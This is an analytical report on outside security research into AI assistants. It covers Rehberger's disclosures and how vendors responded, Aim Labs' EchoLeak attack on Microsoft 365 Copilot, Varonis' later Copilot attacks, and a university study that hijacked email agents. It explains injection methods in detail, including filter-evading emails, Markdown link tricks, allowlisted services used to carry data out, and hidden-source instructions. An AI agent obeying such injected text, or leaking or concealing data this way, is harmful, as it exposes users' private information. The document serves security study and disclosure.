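An outsider could thus test a leading coding agent for about the price of a cheap laptop, and Cognition's own staff would not have needed to buy access. Rehberger knew from experience which features to try first, which many others did not. He says in Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* that he saw the risk of exposed files as soon as he read the description of one of Devin's tools.

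### How vendors responded

Vendors' responses ranged from a fix within two weeks to no reply. The examples in the table come from Rehberger's posts and slides and from Willison's notes on his work.

| Response | Product | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with a CVE | Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the DNS leak in 11 days |
| Fixed, with a CVE | GitHub Copilot | Microsoft fixed the settings flaw 44 days after Rehberger's report |
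| Fixed, without a CVE | Amazon Q Developer | AWS fixed a code execution flaw in 12 days and published an advisory 82 days after that |
| Fixed, announced by Rehberger | Claude's iPhone app | Anthropic fixed an image leak in 2024 |
| Closed without a fix | Claude's computer-use feature | Anthropic said its disclaimer already covered the risk |
| Closed without a fix | Grok | xAI asked questions for several weeks, then classed all the reports as informational |
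| Unanswered and published unfixed | Devin | Cognition acknowledged the report but did not answer later questions. Rehberger published after more than 120 days |
| Unfixed in the model | Google's Gemini | Rehberger reported in February 2024 that it obeyed invisible text. By December 2025 Google had not changed this in the model or its programming interface |

The table lists both quick fixes and a refusal by Anthropic. The difference seems to depend on what it had told users. Claude Code was supposed to ask before running a risky command, and the DNS attack broke that rule. Anthropic had warned that hostile web pages might mislead the computer-use feature, which operates a whole desktop, so an attack that did this broke no promise. The distinction may not matter much to a user whose password has been stolen, and vendors also draw it differently in their bounty rules.

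AWS's customers could read about the code execution flaw on Rehberger's blog in August, but AWS's own advisory did not appear until 7 October.

### The argument over publishing unfixed flaws

The website for the August series, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), says that vendors had fixed many of the flaws and that the project aims to draw attention to unresponsive vendors and encourage them to act. In the posts, Rehberger argues that users need to know about a flaw to protect themselves. A company that uses Devin cannot fix the product's flaws, but it can keep Devin from accessing important passwords and private networks.

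Willison gives a further reason not to wait indefinitely before publishing. He thinks fixing most of the flaws that vendors left open would have made the products much less useful. The ability to read web pages, run commands and access the internet without restriction makes an agent convenient, but also easy to attack. If a vendor does not intend to remove these features, keeping a flaw secret for another 90 days does little to help users.

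The main argument against publication is that it helps attackers. Many of Rehberger's posts contain working instructions that anyone can copy. He also found that text written to attack one agent often works on others without changes. A post about an unfixed flaw in one product may therefore endanger users of a product he has never tested, and those who don't read security blogs won't see the warning.

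How much this matters depends partly on how easily attackers could find the flaws themselves. Three outsiders found the Copilot flaw around the same time, and another researcher, Elad Beber, independently reported the weakness in Anthropic's file-access tool. Secrecy probably offers only limited protection against flaws that several people can find with known techniques.

Keeping a report private does not guarantee safety either. Willison describes a later case in which the makers of Cline, a coding agent, were slow to act on a private report, and an attacker then released an altered version of their software. The altered version only installed another program, but the attacker could have done far worse. The case supports earlier publication only if the attacker did not learn of the weakness from the researcher's work.

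After four months of unanswered questions, Rehberger had a strong case for warning Devin's users, but the benefit of publishing the exact text of a working attack is more doubtful. He could have told users what an attacker could steal and how to limit the damage without including that text. Some readers would then have found his claims harder to check, and the vendor might have found them easier to ignore.

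### Claude Code's Auto Mode in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the protection that Rehberger had bypassed a year earlier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would by default no longer ask the user to approve each action. Instead, an automated check would allow safe actions and block risky ones. Anthropic said it had tested the system itself and brought in outside testers.

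Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against the Opus 5 model in auto mode, and none succeeded. Twelve days after auto mode became the default, Rehberger published an attack that succeeded in ten of fifteen runs. He tried three versions five times each. Two worked three times and the other worked four times.

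The attack began when the user asked Claude Code to summarise a web page. As The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* explains, Claude then took a series of steps that each seemed reasonable, the last of which ran the attacker's program. At one point Claude refused a suspicious step and found another way to complete the task, as Rehberger had planned. In a few runs it noticed something was wrong and tried to stop the program, but the automated check blocked the attempt, according to Willison (2026).

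Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never obeyed hostile instructions from the page. Rehberger had instead arranged the circumstances so that Claude's sensible decisions led to harm. A filter for hostile instructions might have nothing to block.

Rehberger's result and the commissioned evaluation are compatible. Even if the 72 scenarios had been a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with about 4% of attacks working. Attackers also don't choose at random. They can study one product for as long as they like and need only one method that works. Rehberger's figures are very rough, because three successes in five runs could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and he did not present them as a general success rate.

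Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic had not commented publicly on the finding when The Next Web reported it. On 22 October the company announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic's position is defensible because no automated check will catch every attack, and Rehberger himself recommends relying on a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the internet. But many people will keep a product's default settings, and some won't know how to set up a sandbox. A vendor that replaces a person's approval with an automated check takes on more responsibility for what the check misses, even if the vendor never promised to catch everything.

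Other evidence from 2026 suggests that simple attacks had become much harder. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which some 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, trying to make it reveal a secret. None succeeded. The assistant had explicit instructions not to reveal secrets or obey commands in emails, and participants could attack it only by email. Rehberger had more ways to influence the outcome because he controlled a website and could decide how it responded to each of Claude's requests.

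### What repeated success shows about vendors' testing

Rehberger's August 2025 findings relied largely on techniques that were already public. The image leak had been known for about two years when he found it in Cursor, Amp, Devin and Jules. In October 2024 he made Claude's computer-use feature download and run a program from a web page, and essentially the same attack worked on OpenHands ten months later. A vendor could have found such flaws by trying each technique from his blog on its own product. He writes that vendors who think through possible threats before release should easily catch design flaws such as Copilot's ability to change its own settings.

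OpenAI knew that ChatGPT could leak data through images and had restricted the sites from which it could load them. But the permitted addresses included a group on Microsoft's cloud storage service, where anyone can open an account and log requests. An attacker could rent space there and collect the data. The restriction was sensible, but apparently nobody had checked whether a stranger could obtain one of the permitted addresses. OpenAI has since closed this route.

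Some vendors had probably found the same weaknesses in their own tests and decided to accept them or fix them later. Microsoft was already tracking the Copilot flaw, and Google listed data leaks and code execution through prompt injection as known issues in its Antigravity editor. The Stack reports that Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, tested Copilot Chat with several models and could reliably trick even the most resistant of them. For a buyer, a vendor that knowingly ships a flawed product may be no better than one that never looked for flaws, but the first needs stricter rules about what it releases and the second needs better tests.

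Rehberger's record also can't show how often his techniques fail. He publishes mainly what worked and mentions protections that stopped him, such as Devin's lack of link previews, only in passing. He may have tried the same attacks on other products and found nothing worth reporting. He published flaws in fifteen products in one month, which shows that the weaknesses were common among coding agents in 2025. But without a list of everything he tested, nobody can work out what share of products had them or which vendors tested well enough to stop his attacks.

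## Aim Labs and the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Rehberger studied many products, whereas Aim Security, an Israeli start-up, spent about three months on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. In January 2025 its research team, Aim Labs, found that an outsider could steal a company's private data by sending an employee an email. The team named the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711. The attack works much like the theft from the accountant, but Copilot had several defences that the accountant's assistant lacked, and the researchers had to find a way past each one.

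### From the email to the attacker's server

Copilot answers questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When an employee asks something, Copilot searches the emails, files and Teams chats that the employee can open, and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can send its employees emails that Copilot can search. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' own account of how it attacked Copilot this way.

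The first obstacle was Microsoft's injection filter, a classifier meant to stop hostile instructions from reaching the model. Aim's email was worded as instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI or Copilot, so the filter let it through. Ordinary office email often contains instructions too, so a filter strict enough to catch this message might also block many harmless ones. Ravia adds that developers have few good examples of real attacks to train such filters on.

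The email would then reach the model only if Copilot retrieved it as relevant to something the employee asked. Ravia assumes that Copilot determines relevance by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when two embeddings *a* and *b* point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An email about one subject is close to only a few possible questions, so an attacker can do better by sending many emails, or one long email that the search software will split into passages, each with its own embedding.

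Aim considered filling a long email with copies of the same instructions, each with different random misspellings. Misspellings may change a sentence's embedding a good deal, even when a model can still process its meaning. In a test on one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than that between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". Aim did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so it could not work out which misspellings would cover the most questions. It chose a simpler method and divided the email into sections that looked like guides to common staff matters, such as parental leave or joining the company, and repeated the instructions in each. Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics, though Ravia does not report how often.

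Microsoft seems to have had no defence at this step. Copilot gave the model a stranger's email alongside the customer's internal documents, and the email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the model's context and add it to a web address.

Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation with two main ways to write a link. A writer can put the address directly after the link's text or list it separately, like a footnote. Microsoft's software removed outside links of the first kind but missed the second, so Copilot could display a link that would send data to the attacker if the employee clicked it. The same gap existed for images, which a browser loads without a click.

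Microsoft had also given browsers a list of sites from which Copilot's page could load images, and the attacker's server wasn't on it. The researchers therefore searched the permitted Microsoft sites for a service that would fetch an address on someone else's behalf. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams service that fetches images for link previews worked without an invitation. The employee's browser requested the image through Teams, which fetched it from the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen data.

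The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot normally cites its sources, but it left this one out. *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), points out that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

### Why one failure was not enough

| Defence | How the attack got past it | What would have happened if it had held |
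|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | The email addressed a human reader | The instructions would not have reached the model |
| Removal of outside links and images | The answer used Markdown's other format | The answer would have contained no address to carry the data |
| List of permitted image sites | A Teams service passed the request on | The data would have leaked only if the employee clicked a link |
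| Source references | The email asked its reader not to mention it | The employee could have traced the odd answer to the email |

If the filter alone had failed, Copilot would have collected the data and written it into an address that Microsoft's software then deleted. An attacker who could abuse only the Teams service would have had a way to send data out of Copilot but no data to send. A weaker attack needed just two failures, with the email passing the filter and a link escaping removal. The employee then had to click once, regardless of which sites were on the list for images.

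Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, said in an interview that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and failed because AI is so unpredictable and offers so many places to attack (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Unpredictability may explain why the filter failed, but the other gaps were ordinary programming and configuration mistakes. Microsoft's testers could have checked every Markdown link format and looked for services on the permitted sites that fetch outside addresses. The second check is harder, because the list of permitted sites was long and the teams that ran them may have known nothing about Copilot. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, a Microsoft employee had described the Teams service on a public page for developers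 as a normal part of how link previews work.

### Five months from report to publication

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found further problems in May and completed the fix that month. Aim withheld its findings until 11 June, when both companies published. Gruss told Goldman that the delay was "on the (very) high side", partly because Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Aim waited longer than the usual 90 days, which would have run out in April.

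Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* notes that Microsoft therefore published the CVE only for transparency. Microsoft had promised in 2024 to disclose critical flaws in its cloud services.

Aim may not deserve all the credit. Microsoft credits one of its own employees alongside Aim Labs for finding the flaw, without describing what either contributed. The employee may have found the same weakness independently or discovered the further problems in May. Either way, Mosk's method would count the best-known start-up discovery in AI security as one of Microsoft's own, because a Microsoft employee shares the credit.

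A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that Aim had reported the issue before it affected any customers. Microsoft runs the servers and could search its logs for signs of the attack, but outsiders can't repeat that search. The statement also doesn't address whether customers had been vulnerable. Ravia writes that organisations using Copilot were very likely at risk until the fix, and that he knows of no setting an administrator could have used to prevent the attack.

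### What the score of 9.3 measures

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3, which is critical, while the NVD gave it 7.5, which is high. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows both calculations. Microsoft and the NVD agreed that an attacker could work remotely with little difficulty, needed no account and could read highly confidential data. The scores differ only because Microsoft also judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, and the NVD disagreed on both points.

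Both calculations also assume that the attack needs no user action, although the employee has to ask Copilot a question. Counting that question as user interaction would lower Microsoft's CVSS score from 9.3 to 8.2.

Microsoft itself has not scored similar-sounding flaws consistently. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records that in October 2025 Microsoft gave a score of 9.3 to another Copilot flaw that could disclose information. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) records a third flaw, from March 2026, with the same one-sentence description as EchoLeak but a score of only 7.1. Microsoft decided that this attack required user interaction and that the harm did not spread. The third flaw may have been less serious, but a buyer can't tell from a description that doesn't explain how the attack worked.

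### The "first zero-click" claim

Security researchers borrowed the term "zero-click" from attacks on phones that need no action from the owner. Gruss made that comparison and told Goldman that Copilot reads a user's emails in the background. But SC Media notes that in Aim's demonstration video, the victim asks Copilot about a subject mentioned in the hostile email. The published attack is "zero-click" only in the sense that the victim never clicks a link. The victim must still use Copilot, and Copilot must retrieve the email.

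The claim to be first is weaker. In 2023 Rehberger found that Microsoft's Bing Chat would load an image containing stolen data, which Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* later described as "zero-click image rendering". Embrace The Red's *37C3 New Important Instructions*, a set of slides, lists seven products with leaks through images by November 2023. Vendors had fixed six of them, but OpenAI had decided not to fix the leak in ChatGPT.

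One of the seven, Google's Bard, had a flaw much like EchoLeak. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* (2023) describes how instructions in a shared Google document made Bard put private data into an image address. Google allowed images only from its own sites, but Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* (2023) explains that anyone could use a Google service to run a small program on one of those sites and collect the data. By January 2025, sixteen months after Rehberger reported the flaw to Google, Microsoft and Aim therefore had a public example of how a vendor's own trusted service could be used to get around its list of permitted sites.

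Researchers had also attacked email assistants, including Copilot. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of such attacks, lists Morris II, an experimental worm from March 2024 that entered email assistants through a received message. Its creators used "zero-click" in the title of their paper. In August 2024 Rehberger showed that a hostile email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search the mailbox for login codes. He hid the data in a link using invisible characters, because Microsoft had closed the image route. The same month, Willison (2024), in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, described a video by the researcher Michael Bargury in which Copilot leaked data after a user asked it to summarise a hostile email.

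Further down the post, Ravia makes a narrower claim, that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the assistant to a hostile document or severely limited what an attacker could steal, while EchoLeak did neither. This is defensible, because in Bargury's demonstration the user had to choose the hostile email, but in EchoLeak the user could ask about parental leave and Copilot would fetch the email by itself. The advance lay mainly in this automatic retrieval and in getting past several defences in a major business product.

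The broader version of the claim spread more widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* called the discovery a "world first". Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system, and call earlier attacks largely theoretical. The Bard attack alone contradicts this. EchoLeak was also a researchers' demonstration, with no known victims. Reddy and Gujral's paper relies heavily on Aim's post for its facts, so the two are not independent sources for the claim.

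### What Aim sold and what it gained

Aim Security, founded in 2022, sold software for controlling how companies use AI. Cato Networks (2025), which later bought Aim, says the software monitored employees' use of assistants such as Copilot, protected companies' own AI applications with an "AI Firewall" and checked AI systems for weaknesses during development. A serious flaw in Copilot gave potential customers a reason to want such products.

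Aim publicised the flaw skilfully, giving the story to Fortune in advance. Goldman's article appeared about 80 minutes before the official CVE record. Gruss told her that he "would be terrified" if he led a company introducing AI agents. He also said Aim was offering clients temporary protection for other agents that might have the same weakness. Ravia's post ends by recommending Aim's real-time guardrail but gives no test results for it.

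On 3 September 2025, twelve weeks after publication, Cato Networks announced that it had acquired Aim. Cato sells network and security services to businesses, and this was its first acquisition. SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks acquires Aim Security to expand AI security capabilities* (2025) gives the reported price as $350 million and Aim's previous funding as $28 million. Cato's announcement cites EchoLeak as evidence of the research team's quality. It calls EchoLeak the first reported CVE of its kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is more careful wording than Aim's. Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs, with Ravia as its head.

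Nobody outside the two companies can say how much EchoLeak added to the price. Aim also had a product and large customers, and acquisition talks may have begun before June. But the case shows how a company can afford research that no customer has ordered. Suppose three researchers, each costing $200,000 a year, worked on Copilot for three months. The total of $150,000 would be a lot for an individual hoping to recover it from bounties, but a security company could treat it as advertising and recover it from a few new contracts.

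Through this arrangement, Microsoft and its customers benefited from several months of expert work they had not commissioned, and from an explanation detailed enough for other vendors to check their own products. Aim did not publish early despite its commercial motives, perhaps because a fixed flaw in Copilot was almost as good for publicity as an open one.

### How marketing distorts the record

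A company that earns customers through its discoveries also has reason to make them sound as serious and original as possible. Ravia's post says EchoLeak led to a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity. In security, integrity means protection against unauthorised changes, but EchoLeak stole data, which is a breach of confidentiality. Microsoft rated the effect on integrity as low, and the NVD found none.

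Aim also introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for an attack in which untrusted text makes a model use private data without the user's consent. Ravia defends the term by comparing it to "stack overflow", the name for an error in which a program writes too much data into one area of memory and damages what lies next to it. He argues that naming this type of error helped programmers invent a specific defence, the stack canary, which is a value placed in memory that the program checks for changes. When the report came out, Willison (2025) replied in a blog note, also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, that the pattern was not new and hardly needed a name. He called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

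The term does suggest rules that defenders could enforce, such as never letting an outside email cause Copilot to use internal files. But checking a canary only requires seeing whether it has changed, whereas a guardrail that scans emails for suspicious requests must interpret language, as Microsoft's failed filter did. The term was also useful to Aim, because the company claimed that its product prevented this kind of violation.

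Marketing also influences which products researchers examine. Fortune covered Aim's discovery of a flaw in Copilot, but it probably would not have covered a similar flaw in an obscure company's assistant. Gruss warned that Salesforce's Agentforce might have the same weakness, but Aim did not publish a comparable attack on it. Ten of the thirteen incidents that Damianakis and Psounis collected affected products from Microsoft (including its subsidiary GitHub), OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers have good reason to start with famous products, which have more users, but the extra attention also lengthens those products' public lists of flaws.

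### Three more attacks on Copilot in 2026

Varonis, a data security company outside Microsoft, found the next series of well-known Copilot flaws. It was not a small firm, with more than 2,000 employees and annual revenue above $500 million in 2024. Its researchers published three attacks in eight months, two on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and one on the business version that Aim had studied.

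Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes the first. A link to Copilot Personal could contain a question, which Copilot ran as soon as the page opened. An attacker could write the question and send the link to a victim, and one click would start the theft. A safeguard removed private data from the web addresses Copilot visited, but only on the first attempt. When the researchers asked Copilot to perform each action twice, it deleted a test phrase from the first request but sent it in the second. The attacker's server could then reply with further questions, based on the data it had already received, even after the victim closed the page. Microsoft fixed this in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

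Varonis reported at the time that Reprompt did not affect business customers. Five months later, its researchers were surprised to find that the same kind of link worked in the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. *SearchLeak* (2026) explains how they combined it with two older types of web flaw. Microsoft converted any image code in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image. The list of permitted sites should have blocked the attacker's server, but it included Bing, whose image search would fetch a picture from any address it received. In the demonstration, Bing sent the attacker's server the title of an email containing a security code.

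Bing was already on the list of permitted image sites that Ravia published in June 2025. After EchoLeak, Microsoft knew that a trusted service could carry data out of Copilot, and checking the other permitted services might have shown that the Bing service could too. Microsoft may have checked and missed it, or the Bing service may have changed in the meantime.

Varonis found the third attack partly by questioning Copilot, as its *CoSnitch* (2026) recounts. The researchers asked Copilot Personal why a link could not run a question automatically. Copilot replied that this was impossible, but its explanations revealed an undocumented setting that could be added to a link. When the researchers added it, the question ran automatically. If a victim clicked such a link, an attacker could steal data from any Gmail, Google Drive or calendar account connected to Copilot. A separate weakness let a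 web page plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary, much as Rehberger and Tenable had done with ChatGPT. Varonis reported these flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* gives the severity score as 8.8 and reports no known abuse.

The coverage of these attacks shows the same pressure to exaggerate. Varonis says CoSnitch takes data "from enterprises", but the attack affected the consumer product and would reach company data only if someone had connected a work account or kept work material in a personal one. Varonis also reported that Microsoft had rated SearchLeak "critical", its highest severity label, but Varonis gave no numerical score. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported the rating as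 "10/10 critical", apparently treating the highest label as the highest score. Varonis's pages on Reprompt and CoSnitch both end by offering readers a product demonstration and a free risk assessment.

### Whether Microsoft fixed the weakness or one route

| Attack | Product | How the instructions got in | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email that Copilot retrieved | A Teams service for link previews |
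| Reprompt, January 2026 | Copilot Personal | A question inside a link | Copilot's own visits to web pages |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | A question inside a link | Bing's image search |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Copilot Personal | A question inside a link | Copilot's own visits to web pages |

Microsoft's repairs seem to have blocked individual ways to get data out of Copilot while leaving similar ones open. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both bypassed the list of permitted sites by using a Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses. Reprompt and CoSnitch both sent data out through Copilot's ability to visit web pages. Varonis had already reported CoSnitch when Microsoft fixed Reprompt, so Microsoft knew in January that another attack of the same kind still worked.

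The evidence is less clear about how the attacker's instructions reach Copilot. EchoLeak hid them in data that Copilot retrieved, whereas the links in the three Varonis attacks entered them as the user's question. Even a model that perfectly ignored instructions in emails would have followed the instructions in the links, because they appeared to come from the user. The three attacks therefore don't show that Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak failed. The links needed a different fix, such as making the user read and approve a question before Copilot runs it.

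Gruss argued that the lasting solution to EchoLeak is to redesign agents so that they no longer process trusted and untrusted text together. A customer can partly separate the two by keeping outside email out of Copilot's searches. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some situations. Such a restriction would make a company's employees much safer from an email like Aim's, but Copilot might no longer be able to answer a question about a supplier's latest offer.

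## A university team's test of email agents at scale

Aim Labs attacked one assistant and had to get past several defences. A team of university researchers, also outsiders, tried one kind of attack on dozens of AI email agents, which read a person's mail and can write and send messages. They did much less by hand than Aim Labs, because a language model wrote the hostile emails and software sent them and recorded which ones worked. The attack eventually succeeded against every application in the test.

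### How the team chose and attacked the agents

The team ran two rounds of tests, in 2025 and 2026. For the first, the researchers surveyed 14 popular frameworks, which are ready-made code for building agents, and collected 80 agent applications from GitHub and Hugging Face. They discarded 17 applications that did not run properly. Their software then searched the remaining code for email functions and found them in four frameworks and 22 applications.

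For the second round, the team looked specifically for email agents and found 104 candidates. It inspected their code and documentation by hand and kept the 63 that could complete the test tasks with a test mailbox. Each "instance" counted in the table is one application combined with one model and one email service.

| | First round, 2025 | Second round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks with email tools | 4 | 4 |
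| Email applications | 22 | 63 |
| Language models | 12 | 6 |
| Email services | 20 | 10 |
| Attacks on the team's own test agents | 1,920 | 480 |
| Share of those attacks that succeeded | 66.2% | 73.5% |
| Instances of real applications | 1,404 | 870 |
| Instances the team hijacked | 1,404 | 870 |
| Average attempts per instance | 2.03 | 1.84 across models, 1.89 across email services |

The attacker in these tests could only send the victim an email, as any stranger can. In the first round, the email was written to look like new standing instructions for the agent. In the second, it falsely reported a technical problem with the mailbox and presented the attacker's goal as the fix.

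The researchers tried to make the agents steal private messages, send fraudulent emails to the user's contacts, show the user a false summary and fill the mailbox with junk drafts. An attacker who can steal messages could also get into the user's other accounts, for example by requesting a password reset and having the agent forward the reset link.

Much of the testing ran without human help. In the first round, the open model DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a basic attack into many versions. A program sent each version to the test mailbox and waited five minutes for the agent to process it. People still had to get the applications running, connect the mailboxes and decide what would count as success.

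For the tests on real applications, the researchers put invented sensitive emails in a mailbox they owned, much like the made-up secret in the accountant's files. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent disclosed that information to the attacker. In the first round, this meant that the private data had to arrive in the attacker's inbox. The agent's answer did not reliably show whether an attack had worked, because a hijacked agent often still completed the user's original request.

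### What the success rates mean

The team first attacked simple agents it had built with the four frameworks. In the second round, the attack success rate ranged from 57.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Standard prompt injection templates from earlier research worked in only 5% to 8% of attempts, so a vendor that tested its agent only with those templates could have concluded that the agent was fairly safe.

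The two rounds can't show whether email agents became safer over the year, because the team changed the attack, the models and some of the tasks. The older templates worked poorly, which suggests that newer models resist crude instructions better, but those templates may have differed from the emails that worked in 2025.

In the first round, attempts to make an agent give the user a false summary succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 55% for attempts to make it send an email. Some models asked the user to confirm before sending.

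Of the 127 attacks that failed in the second round, 76 failed because the model doubted the email, refused the action or asked the user first. The other 51 included half-finished attacks, wrong tool choices, missing permissions and software errors. Not all of the failures show good security, because a more capable agent might have completed some of those 51 attacks.

The team reached the 100% rate against real applications by attacking each instance until an attack succeeded. About 49% of the emails worked in the first round and 54% in the second. The failed emails hardly matter to an attacker, who can send more for free. The result also shows that none of the applications had a protection that stopped this attack every time.

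The number of instances makes the study look larger than it was. The 1,404 instances in the first round came from 22 applications, and an application is still the same product when it runs with a different model or email service. The 870 instances in the second round seem to include 63 duplicates, because the tests of different models and the tests of different email services both include every application running GPT-5.2 with Gmail. Removing the duplicates would leave 807 instances of 63 applications.

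All 63 applications were vulnerable. If they were a random sample of email agents, that would imply with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such agents were vulnerable. But the team kept only agents that could complete its tasks, which probably excluded some that could read mail but not send it, and those may be among the safest. The applications also came from GitHub and Hugging Face, so the rate may not apply to a large company's closed product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Most were well known, though, as 41 had at least 1,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow.

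### What disclosure achieved

The team reported the problem to the 67 vendors that make the four frameworks and 63 applications. All four framework makers acknowledged it, but only 18 of the application makers (29%) did. Some of the others may have had no channel for security reports. The reports led to 16 CVEs, but the vendors had not fixed the flaws when the team published its results.

The researchers therefore withheld the CVE identifiers, the names of the affected vendors and the full text of working attacks. They reasoned that attackers could use the identifiers to find products that were still vulnerable. This was more cautious than Rehberger's decision to publish details of the unfixed flaws in Devin, but users probably needed the details less. A Devin customer had no reason to suspect those particular flaws until Rehberger described them. Every email agent in the test was vulnerable,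 so someone who uses an open-source one can reasonably assume that theirs is too, and can withdraw its permission to send mail.

Without identifiers, outsiders can't check the 16 CVEs or see whether vendors later fix them. Research on fuzzing, a way of finding flaws by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs, shows why this matters. *Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) examined 339 CVEs claimed by 35 papers. Only 43% were valid and had been fixed or at least acknowledged by the software's maintainers. The maintainers had ignored 20%, and another 11% were invalid. Some papers reported how many CVEs they had produced but gave no identifiers, which made the claims hard to trace. The email team had a good reason to withhold identifiers, but it will no longer apply once the vendors have fixed their products.

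The team also tested several defences. Telling the model to distrust instructions in emails lowered the attacks' success rate only slightly, from 74% to between 71% and 73%. A tool that limited the agent to actions the user's task required reduced it to 27%. The team then built a check that compared the email's claims about the mailbox with the mail service's own records, and blocked actions that the user's request did not justify. None of 480 attacks got past it. The check targets this type of attack, so a hostile email that makes no claim about the mailbox might need a different defence. Even so, vendors could have greatly reduced the risk without waiting for a better model.

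### Breadth compared with depth

Heinzelmann and Port (2025), in *stealing emails via prompt injections*, built attacks for a single email agent, an approach that shows how much harm an attacker can do in one product, whereas a broad test shows how common a weakness is. They work for the security firm ERNW and published their findings on its blog, Insinuator. The agent was an AI email client that adds an assistant to a Gmail account. They first worked out what data the model could read and which tools it could use, then built several exploit chains using instructions hidden in an email that the user did not have to open.

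The university team would have needed a much larger staff to study 63 applications in this way. It used the same pattern of attack on all of them, and once the attack worked on a product, the team had little reason to look for a more serious flaw there. It would probably have missed a flaw that took knowledge of one application's settings or display code to find.

EchoLeak is a good example of such a flaw, because most of its steps depended on details of Copilot and Microsoft's other services. An automated test that sent Copilot a standard hostile email and watched for stolen data would probably have recorded a failed attack. The email agents were easier targets because they could send mail, so an attacker who controlled one did not need to smuggle data out in an image address.

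Aim, by contrast, proved that a determined outsider could steal data from a well-defended assistant, but couldn't show how many other assistants had similar gaps.

The two kinds of research also take different amounts of effort. Once the university team had built its software, it could test another email agent with some installation work and usually one or two emails. Each further step in a chain like EchoLeak needs a new idea, and researchers may spend weeks finding out that the idea doesn't work.

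Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs falls between the two, since he adapted a few familiar techniques by hand to fifteen products. A university team could do similar work on a larger scale by starting from a deep finding. It could, for instance, search many assistants' lists of permitted services for ones like those that EchoLeak and SearchLeak abused. This would show whether the gap was unique to Microsoft, though someone would first have to discover each product's list.

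### Why academics favour new attacks

Academics need publications rather than customers, and the email study has much of what reviewers value, including a new, named attack, a method that works on many products, and measured success rates. Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates in 2023, when showing that indirect prompt injection was possible was new enough to publish.

Academic security research appears to reward attacks more than defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Of the cited papers from security conferences and journals, 189 were on attacks and 90 on defences. At general AI venues the numbers were almost equal.

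Zhang's main explanation is that attack papers and defence papers face different standards. An attack needs to work only once, perhaps on one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks without making the product much less useful. Every new AI product also gives researchers something new to attack. The email team tested its defence on six models but mainly against its own attack, so it only partly met the higher standard.

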